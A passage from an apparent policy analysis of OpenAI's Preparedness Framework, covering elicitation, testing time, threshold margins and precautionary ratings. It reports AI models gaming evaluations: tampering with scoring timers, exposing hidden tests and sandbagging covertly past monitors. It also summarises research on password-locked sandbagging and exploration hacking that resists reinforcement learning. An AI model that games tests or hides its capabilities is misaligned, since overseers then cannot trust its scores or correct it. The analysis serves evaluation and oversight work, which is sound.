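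Steven Adler told the newspaper that OpenAI deserved credit for setting such a high standard, but that the public ought to know if the company wasn't meeting it. He argued that without these tests, companies might underestimate the worst risks of their models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for fine-tuning, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could manage and that it was open about them in its reports.

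The lack of an agreed method for fine-tuning makes its results hard to interpret. Two teams could train the same model on different data and get very different scores, and if neither score rose, both might just have chosen poor data. But there's no agreed method for prompts or scaffolds either, and OpenAI still uses those. Four months after the article, OpenAI had a fine-tuning method good enough to inform the release of gpt-oss.

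In the same study, Wallace and colleagues also trained a closed model, o4-mini, not to refuse, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss. They wanted to compare the two models to find out whether filtering biological material out of gpt-oss's early training had made it weaker. They weren't trying to rate o4-mini and didn't put it through the full specialised training, but their work shows that OpenAI could apply at least part of the method to a model it kept on its own computers.

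The results give OpenAI some support for not fine-tuning every closed model. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and version 2 already calls for a refusal-free version and the best available scaffolds. If testers do both properly, specialised training may add only a few points. An ordinary customer can't change a closed model's weights, so the attacker OpenAI has in mind may not be able to get those extra points.

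Some customers can change the model, though, if OpenAI offers them fine-tuning as a service. Its principle of matching the tests to the access people will have should cover these customers too. They would have less freedom than the attacker in the gpt-oss study, since OpenAI can inspect their training data and monitor how they use the fine-tuned model. But as Wallace and colleagues point out, training a model for ordinary science or security work can also give it dangerous skills, in which case the data might contain nothing suspicious.

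Theft is a stronger reason to run the test, since a thief could fine-tune a stolen model as freely as the attacker in the gpt-oss study. A group that could steal the weights from OpenAI could probably also find $1 million for computing. OpenAI accepts that it should test a fine-tuned version of a model before publishing the weights, so it should also do this when deciding how carefully to guard them. The 2023 policy came closer to this because it based security on the model's score before mitigations.

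The fine-tuned score would matter only if it changed a model's rating. OpenAI already rates its leading models High in biology and cybersecurity, so they already get the tighter security that rating requires. For Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI has also encrypted the checkpoints and restricted access to them. Testing a fine-tuned version would be most useful for a model just below Critical in either area, or for a smaller model just below High.

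Cost isn't a convincing reason to avoid such tests altogether. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to run automated searches for jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is just over $1 million, about the smallest attacker budget considered in the gpt-oss study. Fine-tuning a larger model would cost more, and experts would have to prepare the data, so doing this for every minor update would be excessive.

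OpenAI could instead fine-tune one leading model in each generation and publish its scores before and after. If the training added six points on a biology test, the company could treat related models within six points of the warning mark as having reached it. Other models wouldn't gain exactly the same amount, especially those with different earlier training, but OpenAI would have a measured figure for the safety buffer that version 2 leaves undefined. The same training might also reveal that a model had deliberately underperformed.

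## How much time the tests were given

Testers need time to build a good scaffold, fine-tune the model and make a version that doesn't refuse requests. If they run out of time, they will usually report a score that is too low. Neither version of the Preparedness Framework sets a minimum testing period. In 2023 OpenAI specified how often staff should test a model and report on it, and in version 2 it requires a set of automated tests before release. Staff could meet either requirement in an afternoon if the software ran fast enough. The Safety Advisory Group isn't guaranteed a minimum amount of time to read the results either.

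The 2023 policy included one defence against rushing. OpenAI planned to hold safety drills, normally at least once a year, to practise responding to an emergency, and it wanted them to take account of "the pressures of our business or our culture". In version 2, OpenAI gave the drills lower priority and turned to continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those attempts may improve the safeguards, but they don't show how the company behaves when a test result threatens a launch.

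### What testers do with the time

The first run of a test often goes wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. For example, the model may write commands in a form that the scaffold can't read, or a tool may crash. Testers find these problems by reading the transcripts, then change the prompt or the scaffold and run the test again. METR did this in 2024 with early versions of o1, which it had for about ten days. Small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

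Evaluators call a failure spurious if the test set-up caused it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 70% of its failures are spurious, a share that came up in discussion of METR's results. Fixing the set-up problems behind those 42 failures could raise the score to as much as 82%, though the model would probably still fail some of the 42 tasks for other reasons.

Each round of reading, fixing and rerunning might take three days, so testers would get two rounds in a week and five in 15 days. If the scores after each round were, hypothetically, 40%, 49%, 54%, 57% and 58%, testers with a week would report 49% and have little idea how much higher the score could go. Testers with 15 days would see that the gains had nearly stopped. A sensible rule would therefore be to continue until another round adds very little, however many days that takes.

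Some tasks also need repair. When OpenAI reviewed OPQA, one of its older tests of AI research ability, it found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, and it used other tests for GPT-5.6. It also had trouble getting CVE-Bench, the test of breaking into web applications, to work on its own systems, and ran only 34 of the 40 challenges. A model that solved 28 of those 34 would score 82%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 70% to 85%.

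Careful checking can lower a score too. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. According to OpenAI, METR caught the model successfully tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR counted successful cheating as failure, but someone who looked only at the scores might have counted those experiments as highly successful.

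A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, almost useless. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
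| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Excluding the cheating attempts gave such a wide interval because METR then had no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With more time, evaluators could reword the tasks, close the loopholes and rerun the long ones to try to collect attempts without cheating. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research.

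Human studies also take time, although OpenAI can do some of the work in advance. It had 19 scientists with doctorates answer its questions about published laboratory procedures, and 12 answer the questions about unpublished ones, and it can compare every later model with their scores. But to find out how much a new model helps people, testers need people to use that model, so they can't start until it exists. In the 2023 policy, OpenAI sketched a study of this kind, in which biologists would write instructions for making a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and GPT. A study in a working laboratory takes even longer, because testers have to wait for cells to grow.

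The models now need more time as well. Astra's attack on a web browser took 41 hours in all, so testers with a week could fit in only four such attempts in a row. More computers would let them run many attempts at once, but wouldn't shorten any of them or let testers use what they learned from one attempt to improve the next. If testers change the model afterwards, they also need time to repeat at least some of the tests on the final version.

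### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Sun Journal, which also carried the story, quotes one of its three anonymous sources: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

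OpenAI did not dispute the length of time. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The same person said the company was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams, and that the company would allow more time in future.

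The team practised the tests for a few weeks before the week of testing so that it could start as soon as it received the model. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed a fallback plan with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

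This preparation removes much of the waiting, but the team couldn't use its practice runs to learn which prompts and tools would suit a model it didn't yet have. The fallback plan made it easier for OpenAI to act on a bad result, which is valuable when a launch date is fixed, but it gave no protection if a hurried test missed an ability. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

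The hurry probably did no harm in this case. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and a year later OpenAI rated o3, a much stronger model, below High in every area. The precedent is more worrying, because a company used to one-week tests on safe models may keep the same schedule for a dangerous one.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, says the newspaper drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days for their assessments. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. The newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition from companies such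 as Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. There were no binding global rules on AI safety testing at the time, so OpenAI was largely free to set that balance itself.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before it had a Preparedness Framework, and presumably had to devise many of its tests during those six months. When it tested o3, it already had tests it had used on o1. Running an existing test on a similar model should take much less time than devising a new one.

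Windows Central reports that, according to one of the newspaper's sources, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into its six months of testing. This is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't identify the capabilities. If it is right, tests written beforehand would have missed them unless someone had already thought to look for them.

After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. Nine months later, eight people told the Financial Times that testers were getting less time. Four days after that story appeared, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not commit to a minimum testing period in it, and explained why it needed faster tests.

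### Time for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator usually starts later than OpenAI's own staff and knows less about the model. METR's access before release has varied but has not steadily shrunk. It had about ten days with o1, then received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released that model in February 2025. Its work on o3 and o4-mini in April spanned 15 days, about twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5, even though the Financial Times report appeared that same month. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have given other testers less time than METR, and 15 days is still very short compared with six months.

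According to OpenAI's summary of the o3 work, METR suggested accounting for known gaps in elicitation, among other ways to provide stronger assurances. Evaluators who know that their scaffold limits a model's performance can try to estimate by how much, even if they lack the time to build a better one. But the estimate will be rough if they have had access to the model for only two weeks.

Later accounts say more about the kind of access evaluators had than about how long they had it. OpenAI has supported outside laboratories' work on early checkpoints since GPT-4, and gives GPT-5 as an example. It calls this testing open-ended, meaning that the evaluators use their own methods, not that they have unlimited time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to the final checkpoint, a refusal-free version and the model's full chain of thought, but doesn't give a number of days. METR's report is dated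 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's system card, so METR had finished its work before the card came out.

OpenAI's summary of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests on the same model refers to "early access", which could mean three days or three months. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Apollo Research tested as "near-final", which helps readers judge whether the results apply to the released model, but not whether Apollo had enough time.

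OpenAI can help evaluators make better use of a short testing period by sharing what it already knows. For the GPT-5.6 tests, it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software. An evaluator who receives a working scaffold on the first day can skip several rounds of trial and error. When METR tested an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked OpenAI for specific assurances that it hadn't missed any useful tools or elicitation techniques. Many of METR's checks against badly underestimating the model relied on those assurances.

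Such assurances save a lot of time, but they are only as good as OpenAI's own search. If OpenAI's staff had only a few days to look for a better scaffold, they may honestly tell METR that they know of none. METR's result would then be too low for the same reason as OpenAI's, and the agreement between the two results would make the score look more reliable than it was.

### Whether automated tests can replace the time

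In version 2, OpenAI justified automated tests by the pace of its releases. A company that launches a model every few weeks can't organise a laboratory study for each one, so OpenAI proposed to check the automated tests with periodic deep dives, but it didn't say how often these should happen.

A script can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, without anyone having to schedule a week with a virologist. It also asks them the same way each time, which makes models easier to compare. Testers who spend less time on routine work have more for difficult work, unless the company brings the launch forward.

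Automated tests give scores quickly, but they use prompts, tools and time limits chosen for earlier models. A new model may need different ones to do its best, and the test will produce a score even without them. Testers therefore still have to check whether the model could score higher.

That extra work can move a model's score past the warning mark. On the test of practical know-how for biological weapons, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65%, 15 points below the mark. OpenAI's correction for refusals raised the score to as much as 83.8%, almost 4 points above it. After people found this problem, OpenAI built the correction into the test, which now detects refusals automatically.

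OpenAI might also be able to automate part of the search for better elicitation. It already runs a similar automated search for jailbreaks. The 700,000 GPU-hour search it ran before releasing GPT-5.6 would take about three days on the equivalent of 10,000 A100 chips. A similar program could try thousands of prompts and scaffolds on a capability test and keep whichever raised the score.

But a program like that would favour anything that raised the score, including cheating. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and a search that rewarded high scores might select for this behaviour. The program also couldn't reliably detect impossible tasks, such as some of those in OPQA. People would still have to read a good sample of the transcripts, though the program could reduce the number of scaffolds they had to consider.

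A test with a short time limit can underrate a model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a "Lite" version of PostTrainBench, a test in which the model has to improve a smaller model by training it further. The Lite version allows five hours instead of ten, so a model that needs eight hours to do its best work would score lower on it. OpenAI handled ExploitGym better by reporting results under both a two-hour and a six-hour limit, which lets readers see how much the extra four hours helped.

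The deep dives are supposed to catch errors in the automated tests, but under version 2, OpenAI is most likely to run them when the automated scores are high. The policy specifically mentions models that appear to be near Critical, and a model won't appear to be near Critical if its score greatly understates its abilities. To find out whether an automated test misses abilities, OpenAI would have to schedule some deep dives on models that scored low.

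In cybersecurity, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol, like GPT-5.5 before it, through research campaigns lasting several days, and concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level. The campaigns could be supervised and redirected while they ran. This makes them hard to rush, because redirecting a campaign is useful only if there is enough time left to follow the new direction.

### The extra weeks for Astra

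OpenAI took longer to test Astra in the summer of 2026. It was under unusual pressure to be careful when it announced on 7 August that it was delaying the release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had written to OpenAI and Anthropic the day before, demanding more information about their security practices after recent break-ins by AI models.

OpenAI reached its final decision 25 days after the announcement. By then it had gathered more evidence and run more tests, and it considered the Critical rating more than a possibility. It suspected that training had helped Astra get its perfect score on ExploitBench, so it had also built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws during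 the test.

To get that result, someone had to doubt a perfect score, collect newer flaws, build working tasks from them and run both models again. More automation of the original test would not have produced it.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release mainly to strengthen and test the model's protections, not to extend the capability tests, though those could continue in the meantime. It also planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, which would give it more time to study them before many people could use them.

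Astra got these extra weeks because its early results were alarming. GPT-4o's testers had a week, and would have got more time only if they had found something in that week. Dividing effort this way is reasonable when the first results are roughly right. But a model that scores too low at first, perhaps because of a poor scaffold or a few broken tasks, needs further testing the most, and under OpenAI's policy nobody has a reason to delay that model's launch.

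## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

The Safety Advisory Group has to decide questions such as whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The tests don't measure this directly, so OpenAI chooses tasks that someone causing the harm would need to be good at, and decides in advance what score on each would be worrying.

### How OpenAI sets the marks

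Most of the marks for the High threshold in biology come from testing people. SecureBio gave its virology questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%, with a 78th percentile score of 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that score to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. It also uses the 80th percentile for its two tests of laboratory procedures. Someone could reasonably argue for using the average expert's score instead, since a novice would learn plenty from an average expert. That would lower the virology mark by nearly 9 percentage points.

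The marks for Critical are less certain because an unprecedented danger has no human baseline. OpenAI chose the marks for its three newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. A mark that OpenAI fixes before testing one model may also change for the next. When it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the mark was 80% for designing DNA sequences and 50% for predicting which proteins bind. In the Astra card, those marks are 90% and 30%. The changes didn't affect a rating, because no model came close to any of these marks.

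In version 2, OpenAI says it wants tests with high recall, meaning they flag nearly every dangerous model, and high precision, meaning they flag few models that aren't dangerous. Lowering a mark usually improves recall and worsens precision. Low marks would suit OpenAI's process fairly well, since the group can order a deep dive on any model that seems to have been flagged by mistake.

The group also weighs how sound the test methods were, as part of what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Astra scored almost 9 points below one of the four marks for High in biology, even with its refusals counted as correct, but OpenAI still treated it as High.

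OpenAI reasons differently about the Critical threshold. It thinks anyone developing a new biological threat would have to get past several bottlenecks, including design, and its four current tests for Critical all concern design. If a danger requires several skills, a model that clearly lacks one of them can't cause it alone. Astra scored below all four marks, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. This reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion depends on the low scores being reliable.

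Of the four tests, Astra came closest to the mark on one that involved predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. The score measures how well the model ranks the variants, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Astra scored 0.528, and the mark is 0.600. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, so Astra closed about three quarters of the gap between that method and the mark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, which at least suggests that scores weren't rising quickly towards the mark from one model to the next.

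### Why a low score can't settle the question

If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it can break into a network like that one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. This is why OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

UK AISI applied the same principle to a test it reported in December 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released that year to defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, defeated it in all 12 attempts. The institute said that even these results were a minimum, and that the models could probably do more.

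A lower bound holds only for the conditions of the test, though. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than the researchers intended. The results therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but this doesn't prove that it would also have failed with a better scaffold.

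OpenAI rules out some level of ability with almost every release, although the principle, taken literally, would never allow it to. For example, it ruled out Critical cyber ability in GPT-5.6 Sol and High self-improvement ability in Astra. In practice, the decision depends on how much higher the score could plausibly go. No ordinary improvement in prompts or tools would have lifted Astra from 11% to the 90% mark in the DNA-design test, but such an improvement could lift a model that is one point below a mark past it.

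### One model with four scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test has an indicative threshold of 50%. An early checkpoint that refuses some tasks scores 30%. The final version scores 33%, but it refuses a quarter of the tasks. A copy that never refuses scores 44%, and when testers give that copy better tools, it scores 49%.

| What the testers ran | Score | Score plus a 5-point margin |
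|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, with refusals | 30% | 35% |
| Final version, with refusals | 33% | 38% |
| Final version, refusals removed | 44% | 49% |
| Final version, refusals removed, better tools | 49% | 54% |

All four scores are below the threshold, but they don't show that the model is safe. The score rose by 19 points as the testers improved their work, and one more point would have reached the threshold. The improvement they didn't try would probably have added at least that much.

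With a 5-point safety margin, the kind of buffer Stein-Perlman wanted, the testers would treat any model that scored at least 45% as possibly over the threshold. The final score of 49% is within the margin, so they can't rule the capability out, but they haven't shown that the model has it either. They could order a deep dive to find out, or apply the High safeguards in the meantime.

The third row shows why testers shouldn't rely too much on the margin. Testers who stopped after removing refusals would have added 5 points to 44%, for a total of 49%, and ruled the capability out. Better tools alone then used up the whole margin, leaving nothing for fine-tuning or longer runs. A fixed margin therefore works only if testers have already done most of the elicitation. Testers who had tested only the early checkpoint would have needed a 20-point margin to reach the same conclusion as those who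 had elicited the model's capabilities properly.

### Where a margin could come from

Part of the margin has to cover chance, which could account for all 5 points on a test of 100 questions. The rest has to cover the elicitation that testers didn't do. OpenAI could estimate that part by rerunning a model it released a year ago with the best scaffold available today. If the score rose from 41% to 48%, 7 points would be a reasonable first guess at how much a year of progress in scaffolds might add to a new model's score. The older model's weights haven't changed, so it couldn't have learned the answers since its release, but testers would have to stop it from finding them on the web.

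The average of such gains could mislead, because a single improvement sometimes makes a whole group of tasks possible. Suppose better scaffolds added 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 points to the scores of five older models. The average gain is 5 points, but a 5-point margin would have been far too small for the fifth model. Since OpenAI tracks only very severe harms, the largest past gain seems a better guide than the average. A 17-point margin would flag more models that are harmless, and OpenAI would have to run more deep dives to clear them.

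OpenAI should also choose the margin before it sees the scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling thresholds when designing a test, instead of debating them during the evaluation, and measuring ability both at the dangerous level and within a certain margin of it. Otherwise, a team with a launch date to meet and a score of 49% could justify a margin of only half a point.

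### When a model might be holding back

A model can also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI studies sandbagging but doesn't rate each model on it. OpenAI's definition covers both a model's ability to underperform and its tendency to do so. These need different evidence, and so far the evidence on ability is much stronger than the evidence on tendency.

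When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on capability tests and hide it, the model did worse and monitors usually failed to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to catch. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It also found that telling Astra about a monitor, without asking it to evade detection, didn't lead it to hide its sandbagging in this test.

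Astra was following instructions, so none of this is evidence that it underperforms without being told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly notes that its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

OpenAI would find it hard to tell if Astra deliberately underperformed. Suppose a monitor catches one in ten such cases. If a model did this on ten separate occasions, there is about a 35% chance that the monitor would miss all ten. A clean record from this monitor is therefore only mildly reassuring, but it would be strong evidence if the monitor caught nearly every case.

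A model that sandbags only on tests also has to recognise them. According to the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra. About half of the Astra samples that Apollo Research collected at the highest reasoning setting had already included a statement in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen weren't substantial evidence about how Astra would behave outside tests.

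Apollo was testing Astra's conduct, so its warning applies less directly to capability tests. A model that knows it is being tested can sandbag, but its awareness doesn't show that it has any reason to. If it was trained to get high scores, it may try harder instead, as students usually do when they know an exam has started.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology tests. OpenAI's tests for the High threshold showed a slight decline, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether or not this was a conscious choice. But the evaluators used different tasks, and OpenAI had recently adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, which could lower some scores and not others. The pattern is therefore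 weak evidence of sandbagging, though it is a good reason to investigate.

### What the two remedies need

The first of the two remedies in version 2, elicitation that overcomes sandbagging, needs a method that works even when the model resists it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested several candidates. The research team, which included people from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two sides. One side prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other side, without knowing the password, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. The first side could confirm that each hidden ability was real by supplying the password and checking that the score rose.

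Neither prompting nor training the models to stop refusing reliably recovered the hidden ability. The training nearly eliminated refusals, but scores on most tests fell. This matters for OpenAI because a version trained not to refuse addresses open refusals, but the same training could leave a model that quietly gives wrong answers unchanged.

Fine-tuning on the task itself worked much better. The investigators trained each underperforming model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, which was enough to bring out its full performance. Training on a different subject sometimes failed. One model did badly only on hacking puzzles, and training it on correct answers to other kinds of question didn't help. The investigators ran out of time to train it on the puzzles and wrongly judged it harmless. When they later trained it on one correct puzzle solution, its score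 rose by about 35 points.

The password had raised that model's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning must have done more than remove the deliberate underperformance. It also raised some scores of models that weren't underperforming on purpose. The gains could be very large in noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

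These extra gains make it harder to identify a sandbagging model, and in the final round the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly. The gains matter less when setting a rating, because the rating should reflect how well the model can perform, whatever held it back before. Testers still need to check that the improvement carries over to new questions, so that they don't mistake a memorised answer for a dangerous skill.

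The remedy also needs a correct demonstration. This is easy to get for a hacking puzzle with a known solution, but one may not exist for a Critical biological threat, and writing one could itself be dangerous. Taylor and colleagues took their demonstrations from a stronger model. OpenAI can't do this for its most capable model, so it would need either solutions written by experts or harmless tasks similar enough to the dangerous one for the training to carry over.

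Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be too encouraging. A model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms without being deliberately trained to. Both underperforming models in the final game also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers.

Reinforcement learning seems to be a less reliable remedy. In one common method, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that score above the group's average. If one of eight attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 1/8, so training reinforces the successful attempt. If the model deliberately fails all eight, every score equals the average, so training doesn't reinforce any of them.

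Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid successful attempts in this way and found that they could resist reinforcement learning on biology and AI research tasks. The biology set-up imitated the one Wallace and colleagues had used to look for the worst that gpt-oss could do. Fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly recovered the suppressed ability, so testers would probably do better to start with demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues also found that leading models could reason explicitly about suppressing their attempts if they had enough information about their training, but mostly lacked a tendency to act on such plans.

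Testers may be able to recover hidden abilities without retraining a model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered nearly all of the lost performance in eleven password-locked models by changing the models' internal activity. But the change that worked depended on how each model had learned to underperform, which testers of a real model might not know.

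The second remedy, the upper bound, doesn't require testers to get the model to perform at its best, but it does require evidence from outside the suspect test. Testers could look at the model's scores on harmless tasks that use similar skills, or at how earlier models with similar general ability scored on the dangerous tasks. Suppose models as good at programming as the new one usually score between 55% and 65% on a hacking test, and the new one scores 40%. A cautious tester would use 65% as the upper bound until someone explained the gap.

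That method works poorly when the model is the first of its kind, since no earlier model is a good comparison. It also assumes that the model isn't holding back on the harmless tasks too. If testers can't reliably detect sandbagging, they won't know when to apply the bound and would have to use it routinely. A 5-point margin wouldn't be enough, because Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by at least 10 points.

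### Ratings made as a precaution

OpenAI has several times given a model the higher rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it announced that it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

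OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By July, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the smallest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The biology rating for Astra was also precautionary.

Once a company has built safeguards for one model rated High, it can often reuse them for the next. OpenAI expects this in version 2 of the framework, saying that most releases may need few new protections. A precautionary High rating therefore takes much less work after the first. This makes later High ratings weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution, although they still protect against the same mistakes.

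### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A Critical rating for Astra was more burdensome because it required new safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

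Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench contributed to the decision, but less than it might seem. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8. The model gets partial credit for intermediate steps towards an attack, and full credit if it runs code of its choice in any of five attempts. Astra's score was perfect even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

One task shows why OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the answers. The model failed to exploit the task's 2023 flaw, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that. The attack on the software succeeded, but it was a poor measure of whether Astra could exploit an unfamiliar flaw. ExploitGym's stricter rule requires a judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

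To reduce the chance that Astra was relying on memory, OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while producing far less text. It also used two unreported flaws during the test, which is stronger evidence that it wasn't relying on memory, since it couldn't have memorised them from public reports.

The expert-led tests came closest to the definition of Critical. Besides attacking the browser, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the system. It had access to source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. In another new test, based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws there were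 previously unknown.

Some evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's reading that a browser and an operating system are enough seems better than a stricter reading of "many", because both are among the best-defended kinds of software in wide use and Astra succeeded without human guidance. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests show only that it didn't beat those targets under Irregular's conditions, and by OpenAI's own principle that result is a lower bound. Waiting for a longer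 list of hardened systems would have meant developing and perhaps releasing the model without Critical safeguards in the meantime.

### Whether judgment could excuse a crossing

If the Safety Advisory Group can judge a model more capable than its scores indicate, it can presumably judge one less capable. Suppose a model scores 52% on a test with a cutoff of 50%. The group could decide that some questions were too easy, or that the test had become saturated, and conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Without a published margin, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the group had a sound reason or had picked one to justify the result it wanted.

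The wording of version 2 allows this. Version 2 also includes modest protections, which make a bad excuse more embarrassing but don't prevent it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, let employees request a summary, and publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

Removing judgment would be worse, because testers will always find some tests broken and others too easy, and somebody has to decide what the remaining evidence means. Under a rule based only on scores, the perfect ExploitBench result would have been accepted without any check on whether Astra had memorised the flaws. A rule based on a literal count of hardened systems might have kept Astra at High.

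OpenAI could instead make it harder to lower a rating by judgment than to raise one. It could publish each margin before testing begins and let the group raise a rating whenever it has reason to worry. The group would need a new and better test showing that the first result was wrong before it could treat a model that had reached a mark as below the threshold. OpenAI did roughly this when it rebuilt ExploitBench.

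Such a rule would help most in self-improvement, because OpenAI benefits directly from models that speed up its research. Astra solved 32 of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's experiments, which OpenAI says was still below the High threshold. A 5-point margin on this test amounts to two problems. Later in 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, and Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting this. If OpenAI had published a margin, readers could have seen whether the earlier Astra was well below the High threshold or within two problems of it.

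## What outsiders can check

Most readers of a system card can check whether OpenAI has disclosed enough about a test to make a low score believable, but they can't repeat the test themselves. They don't have access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and OpenAI withholds some of the questions so that models can't learn the answers.

### Eight questions for a system card

The table shows whether OpenAI's account of its capability tests in the GPT-6 Astra card answers eight questions. "Partly" means that OpenAI answers the question for some of the tests in that area, or answers it incompletely.

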